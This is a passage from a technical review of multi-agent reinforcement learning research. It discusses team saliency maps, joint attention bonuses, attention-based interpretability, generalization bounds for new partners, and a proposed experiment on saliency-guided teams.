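Each agent's part of the team's saliency map is its own gradient multiplied by its weight. (If the weights themselves depended on the agents' images, there would be further terms.)

Suppose two agents have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and each sees four pixels with gradients of 4, 2, 1 and 0:

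| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, weight 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second agent, weight 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

A mask that keeps the top four of the eight pixels across both agents' maps leaves three for the first agent and one for the second. Thresholding each agent's map separately leaves two for each.

Separate thresholds look like the better choice. The weight describes how much an agent's value counts towards the team's, but each agent picks the action with the highest value under its own $Q_i$. Multiplying those values by 0.1 doesn't change which is highest, so the second agent needs its pixels as much as the first does. Separate thresholds also give the same masks for any positive weights.

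If the consistency loss acts on the team value, contributions can cancel between agents as well as between pixels. Suppose the pixels outside the masks add 0.1 to the first agent's Q-value and subtract 0.9 from the second's. If the team value weights these Q-values by 0.9 and 0.1, the contributions become 0.09 and −0.09, so the loss is zero even though the background shifts the second agent's Q-value by 0.9. Applying the loss to each $Q_i$ separately would prevent cancellation between agents.

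*NA²Q* (2023) uses a more complicated team value, which models interactions among the agents' values in pairs and larger groups. If the team value contains a term such as $Q_1Q_2$, the first agent's gradient includes a factor of $Q_2$, so its saliency map changes whenever $Q_2$ does, even if the first agent's image stays the same. *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* warns that the performance of methods that split up the team value depends heavily on how they split it. A saliency map computed from the team value would also depend heavily on the split.

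One multi-agent method does train on attributions. *Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies integrated gradients to the team value and sums the scores of each agent's observation and action features to get that agent's share of the credit. The integration path follows the states and actions that occurred until the end of the episode, rather than fading in from a black image. By completeness, the agents' shares add up to the whole change in value along the path. However, the attributions only determine how much credit each agent gets, not which pixels it should rely on.

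### Rewarding agents for attending to the same thing

The closest thing to a saliency loss for a team is the joint attention bonus that Lee, Jaques and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning*. Each agent's network has an attention layer that assigns a weight to every cell of a grid world, and the weights add up to 1. With $A_t^k$ for agent $k$'s map at time $t$, all agents receive the bonus

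$$r_t^{JA}=-\sum_{j}\sum_{k}\text{JSD}\big(A_t^k\,\|\,A_t^j\big).$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare each of two maps with their average and is zero if the maps are identical. Each agent maximises its usual reward plus $\beta r_t^{JA}$. The weight $\beta$ rises from 0 to 0.01 over the first 200,000 steps, because the maps are noisy early on.

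The bonus is quite weak. If two agents put all their attention on different cells, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The double sum counts the pair twice, so the penalty is about 0.014 per step. In one of the tasks, a berry is worth 1 point, so the agents could disagree completely for 72 steps before the penalties added up to the value of one berry.

The bonus also doesn't depend on which object the agents both attend to. The penalty is zero whether they attend to the same stag or the same wall, so only the task reward gives the agents a reason to attend to the stag.

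Lee and colleagues tested the bonus on four tasks, comparing it with the same attention network without the bonus:

| Task | What the agents do | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Meetup | Gather at one of several landmarks | Better coordination |
| ColorGather | Collect coins of the same colour | About the same final performance |
| StagHunt | Collect berries alone for 1 point, or catch a stag together for 5 points each | Only agents with the bonus learnt to catch stags |
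| TaskList | Complete six steps in the right order, with an expert nearby | Novices learnt faster |

In ColorGather, agents can do well by collecting whatever is closest, so there is little need to coordinate.

Lee and colleagues also used two other baselines on the coordination tasks: agents that learnt independently without attention, and MADDPG, an algorithm whose critic receives the actions of all agents during training. Agents trained with the bonus outperformed both. But Lee and colleagues tuned their own method and used the default settings for MADDPG, so the comparison with the same network trained without the bonus is more informative. That network also outperformed MADDPG.

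They then ran the best policy from each method for 30 episodes in altered environments. The alterations filled 10% of the open space with walls, changed the number of landmarks from three to one or five, varied the number of coins or colours, and removed either all the berries or all the stags. The attention agents, with or without the bonus, did at least as well as the baselines in every case except the one without stags.

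That exception arose because the baselines had only learnt to collect berries, which is the right policy when there are no stags. The agents with the bonus had a large advantage when there were only stags, because no other agents had learnt to catch them. Both results reflect what the agents learnt in training more than how well they generalise.

None of this tests resistance to visual distraction, because the agents saw an encoded grid with the type and colour of the object in each cell, not pixels. Every agent also saw the whole grid, so a given cell meant the same place on every agent's saliency map. If each robot had its own camera, the same pixel would show different places, and matching the maps pixel by pixel would make no sense unless they were first projected onto a common floor plan.

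### Saliency as a moment in time

In *MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025), saliency refers to the time steps at which an agent's action matters, so the method is less related to pixel guidance than its name may suggest. A mask network gives each state a number between 0 and 1. If the number is above 0.5, the agent follows its policy. Otherwise, it takes a random action. If the random action barely changes the reward, the step wasn't important. The agents share the states in which they acted randomly so that the others can explore elsewhere.

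Each agent runs in its own copy of the environment, so the "team" in Maliha and Hougen's Pong experiment is a group of separate learners that pool their experience. This avoids the problem of partners changing the task for each other. Finding the important moments also doesn't show which pixels matter. Maliha and Hougen report an average Pong reward of 22.5, which is above the standard game's maximum of 21, so the figure must be wrong or on another scale.

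### Partners that matter and partners that don't

Motokawa and Sugawara (2022), in *Distributed Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Coordination against Noise*, come closer to the problem of telling partners apart. Their model, DA3-X, contains a "saliency vector", which is a list of 64 trained numbers, not a saliency map. An attention layer combines this vector with the agent's observation to produce a summary of what the agent needs. The agent chooses its action from this summary alone. The attention weights between the vector and the cells of the agent's 7 by 7 view form a map.

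Motokawa and Sugawara ran an experiment in which four such agents collected objects on a grid while two others wandered without collecting any. They placed one agent near two objects at different distances. When a cooperative partner stood near the closer object, the agent gave the partner a weight of 0.125 and went for the farther object. When a wanderer stood there instead, the agent gave it a weight of 0.028 and took the closer object.

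This behaviour is sensible, and it shows that an agent can learn to treat partners differently according to what they do. But the agents had trained with the wanderers, and each partner's identity had its own input channel, so an agent could have learnt only which two identities to disregard. Giving a wanderer's identity to a cooperative agent would show whether the agents had learnt anything more general. The map alone also isn't enough to tell which object an agent will choose, because the agent went for the farther object although the closer one had a larger weight (0.124 against 0.100).

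In another experiment, which resembles the distractor tests, the agents got a 9 by 9 view whose outer ring was pure noise, and the attention weights on the ring fell almost to zero. Motokawa and Sugawara use this to explain why DA3-X collected nearly as many objects with the noisy ring (230) as without noise (232). However, an ordinary deep Q-network without the attention layer collected 208 with the ring and 210 without noise, so it ignored the ring equally well. The attention layer made a bigger difference when milder noise affected the whole view, where DA3-X collected 81 objects and the ordinary network 42.

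Their later model, DA6-X, also adjusts its attention based on the agent's position on the whole grid. In *Interpretability for Conditional Coordinated Behavior in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Motokawa and Sugawara (2023) tested it with eight agents that could score only in certain regions, so the same partner could be a competitor in one region and irrelevant in another. Where the two competed, the agent gave the partner an attention weight of 0.128 and left the closer object for the partner. Where they didn't compete, the weight was 0.106 and the agent took the object.

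The map hardly changes even though the behaviour changes completely. The average weight in a 7 by 7 view is about 0.02, so the partner stands out in both regions. A mask that kept the highest-ranked cells would probably keep the partner in both and lose the small difference between the maps. Motokawa and Sugawara concede that they have no quantitative test of interpretability, and that this could be fatal in critical applications such as self-driving.

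Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025) did run quantitative tests in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, though on communication links instead of image content. Their simulated robots can't sense each other and have to exchange messages, for example to get through a narrow passage without colliding. An explanation selects a set of links $G_S$ from the full network $G$ as the ones that matter. To check it, Kailas and colleagues compare the policy's output $F$ with those links removed and with only those links present:

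$$\text{Fid}_\Delta=|F(G)-F(G\setminus G_S)|-|F(G)-F(G_S)|.$$

A high value means that removing the selected links changes the output a lot, but removing all the others changes it little. Removing links is the multi-agent equivalent of deleting pixels.

At first, a method that searches for the most informative links gave better explanations than the policy's own attention weights. Kailas and colleagues then added the entropy of the attention weights to the training loss, which pushes each robot to concentrate on a few teammates. For example, equal weights on four teammates have an entropy of 1.39, while a weight of 0.97 on one and 0.01 on each of the others has an entropy of 0.17. With this added term, the attention weights became the best explanation in every task and for every team size, and task performance fell little or not at all.

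So training can make a team's attention maps more faithful, at least for links between robots. But a robot that relies mostly on one teammate may have less to fall back on when someone replaces that teammate.

### How much can a new partner cost?

Mathematical limits on this cost exist, but they are loose. In *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022) describe each agent by a list of $d$ capabilities, such as speed and accuracy, and assume that the rewards and the environment's dynamics depend linearly on them. Suppose a new agent replaces agent $i$, whose influence on the team is $a_i$, and none of its capabilities differs from the old agent's by more than $\epsilon$. The best value the team can achieve then changes by at most

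$$\frac{(s_{max}+\gamma d\,V_{mid})\,a_i\,\epsilon}{\gamma(1-\gamma)},$$

where $s_{max}$ limits the size of the rewards and $V_{mid}$ is half the highest possible value. If the team keeps its old policy, it can fall short of its new best value by up to twice this amount.

With two capabilities, $\gamma=0.99$, $s_{max}=1$ and $V_{mid}=50$, replacing one of four equally influential agents with one that differs by 0.1 gives a bound of about 250, but no team value can exceed 100. The bound also concerns partners' abilities, but two partners with the same abilities can have different habits, such as passing on the left or on the right, and a guided agent may know only one of these habits.

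Mahajan and colleagues point out that agents often have to infer their teammates' abilities, and they prove a similar bound for errors in these estimates. A saliency mask might make the estimates worse. An agent can infer a partner's speed by comparing frames, and SGQN's mask could remove that evidence by blacking out the partner in only the oldest frame. If all the training partners moved at the same speed, this would not hurt performance in training, but the agent would later have trouble with a slower partner.

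### One person's attention for several agents

A person's gaze reflects the decision they are making, so someone steering one robot looks at what matters for that robot, and something else may matter for a robot at the other end of the room. A supervisor could watch from above, and software could project the gaze point into each robot's camera view, but a shelf might hide the object from some of the robots. The supervisor also can't watch every robot at once. Looking at each of four robots for one second in turn leaves each robot without gaze data for three seconds at a time, and the gaze weights in GABRIL fade within about one second.

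The closest evidence is the TaskList experiment by Lee and colleagues. They put two novices in the same environment as one pretrained expert agent and gave the agents a bonus for matching attention maps. The expert's map played a role similar to that of a person's gaze. The novices learnt faster than they did alone, and the bonus provided a benefit beyond that of the attention network. One source of attention may therefore help several learners if they all do the same task and see the same grid. Lee and colleagues suggest joint attention with people as future work.

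A shared map seems less suitable when the agents should divide the work. The four DA3-X agents that collected objects each ended up covering roughly their own quarter of the room. Rewarding them all for attending to the same place would work against that division.

### An experiment with guided teams

A direct test could use Visual MPE, a set of simple team tasks from *Semantic Tracklets* (2021). Each agent sees an image in which the agents and landmarks have different colours. In one task, three or six agents spread out to cover an equal number of landmarks, and in another they push a heavy ball to a landmark. Agents that learnt directly from pixels did worse than agents whose input came from tracked objects, so using the pixels better could noticeably improve their performance.

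The tester would change one thing at a time, as Park and colleagues do when they vary the agent's colour, the background, the camera position and the lighting separately:

| Change after training | What stays the same | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|
| New background | The partners' appearance and policy | Acts as before |
| New colours for the partners | The background and the partners' policy | Acts as before |
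| Partners from a different training run | The background and the partners' appearance | Adapts to what the partners do |

Testing all eight combinations of these changes would also show whether they interact. For instance, an agent might cope with new partners in the familiar scene but lose track of them when a video plays behind them.

The comparison needs three groups of teams, one trained without guidance, one with a separate saliency mask for each agent, and one with random masks of the same size. A fourth group could use the simulator's exact masks of the agents and landmarks. Each group should train once with partners that follow fixed policies and once with partners that learn at the same time. If guidance helps only with fixed partners, the likely cause is that the important pixels change as the partners learn.

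The effect of guidance in a new setting is the guided team's change in score minus the unguided team's. In a made-up example, both teams score 80 in the training scene. With a new background, the guided team scores 70 and the unguided team 50, so the effect of guidance is a gain of 20 points. With new partners, the guided team scores 45 and the unguided team 60, so the effect is a loss of 15 points. An experiment that changed both the background and the partners at once could miss these effects because they would partly cancel.

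New partners might also just be worse at the task, so the tester should again train a fresh agent with them to see what score is possible. The tester should also count each team as one result. Five teams of three agents provide five independent results, not fifteen, because teammates learn from each other's behaviour.

The hardest version of the test would make the partners' colours misleading. In training, red partners always head for the nearest landmark and blue ones for the farthest, and in the test they swap colours. An agent that relies on colour will predict the wrong move, while one that relies on the partner's movement can still get it right. A saliency mask around the whole partner includes both its colour and, over several frames, its movement, so I expect guidance alone to make little difference. Varying the colours during training should work better.

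To test guidance from one person, the experimenter could record someone's gaze while they steer a single agent and use the resulting map for the whole team. In a comparison team, a different person would steer each agent and provide its gaze map. If all the agents share one overhead view, the maps need no projection, and any difference between the teams would come from whose attention they learnt from.
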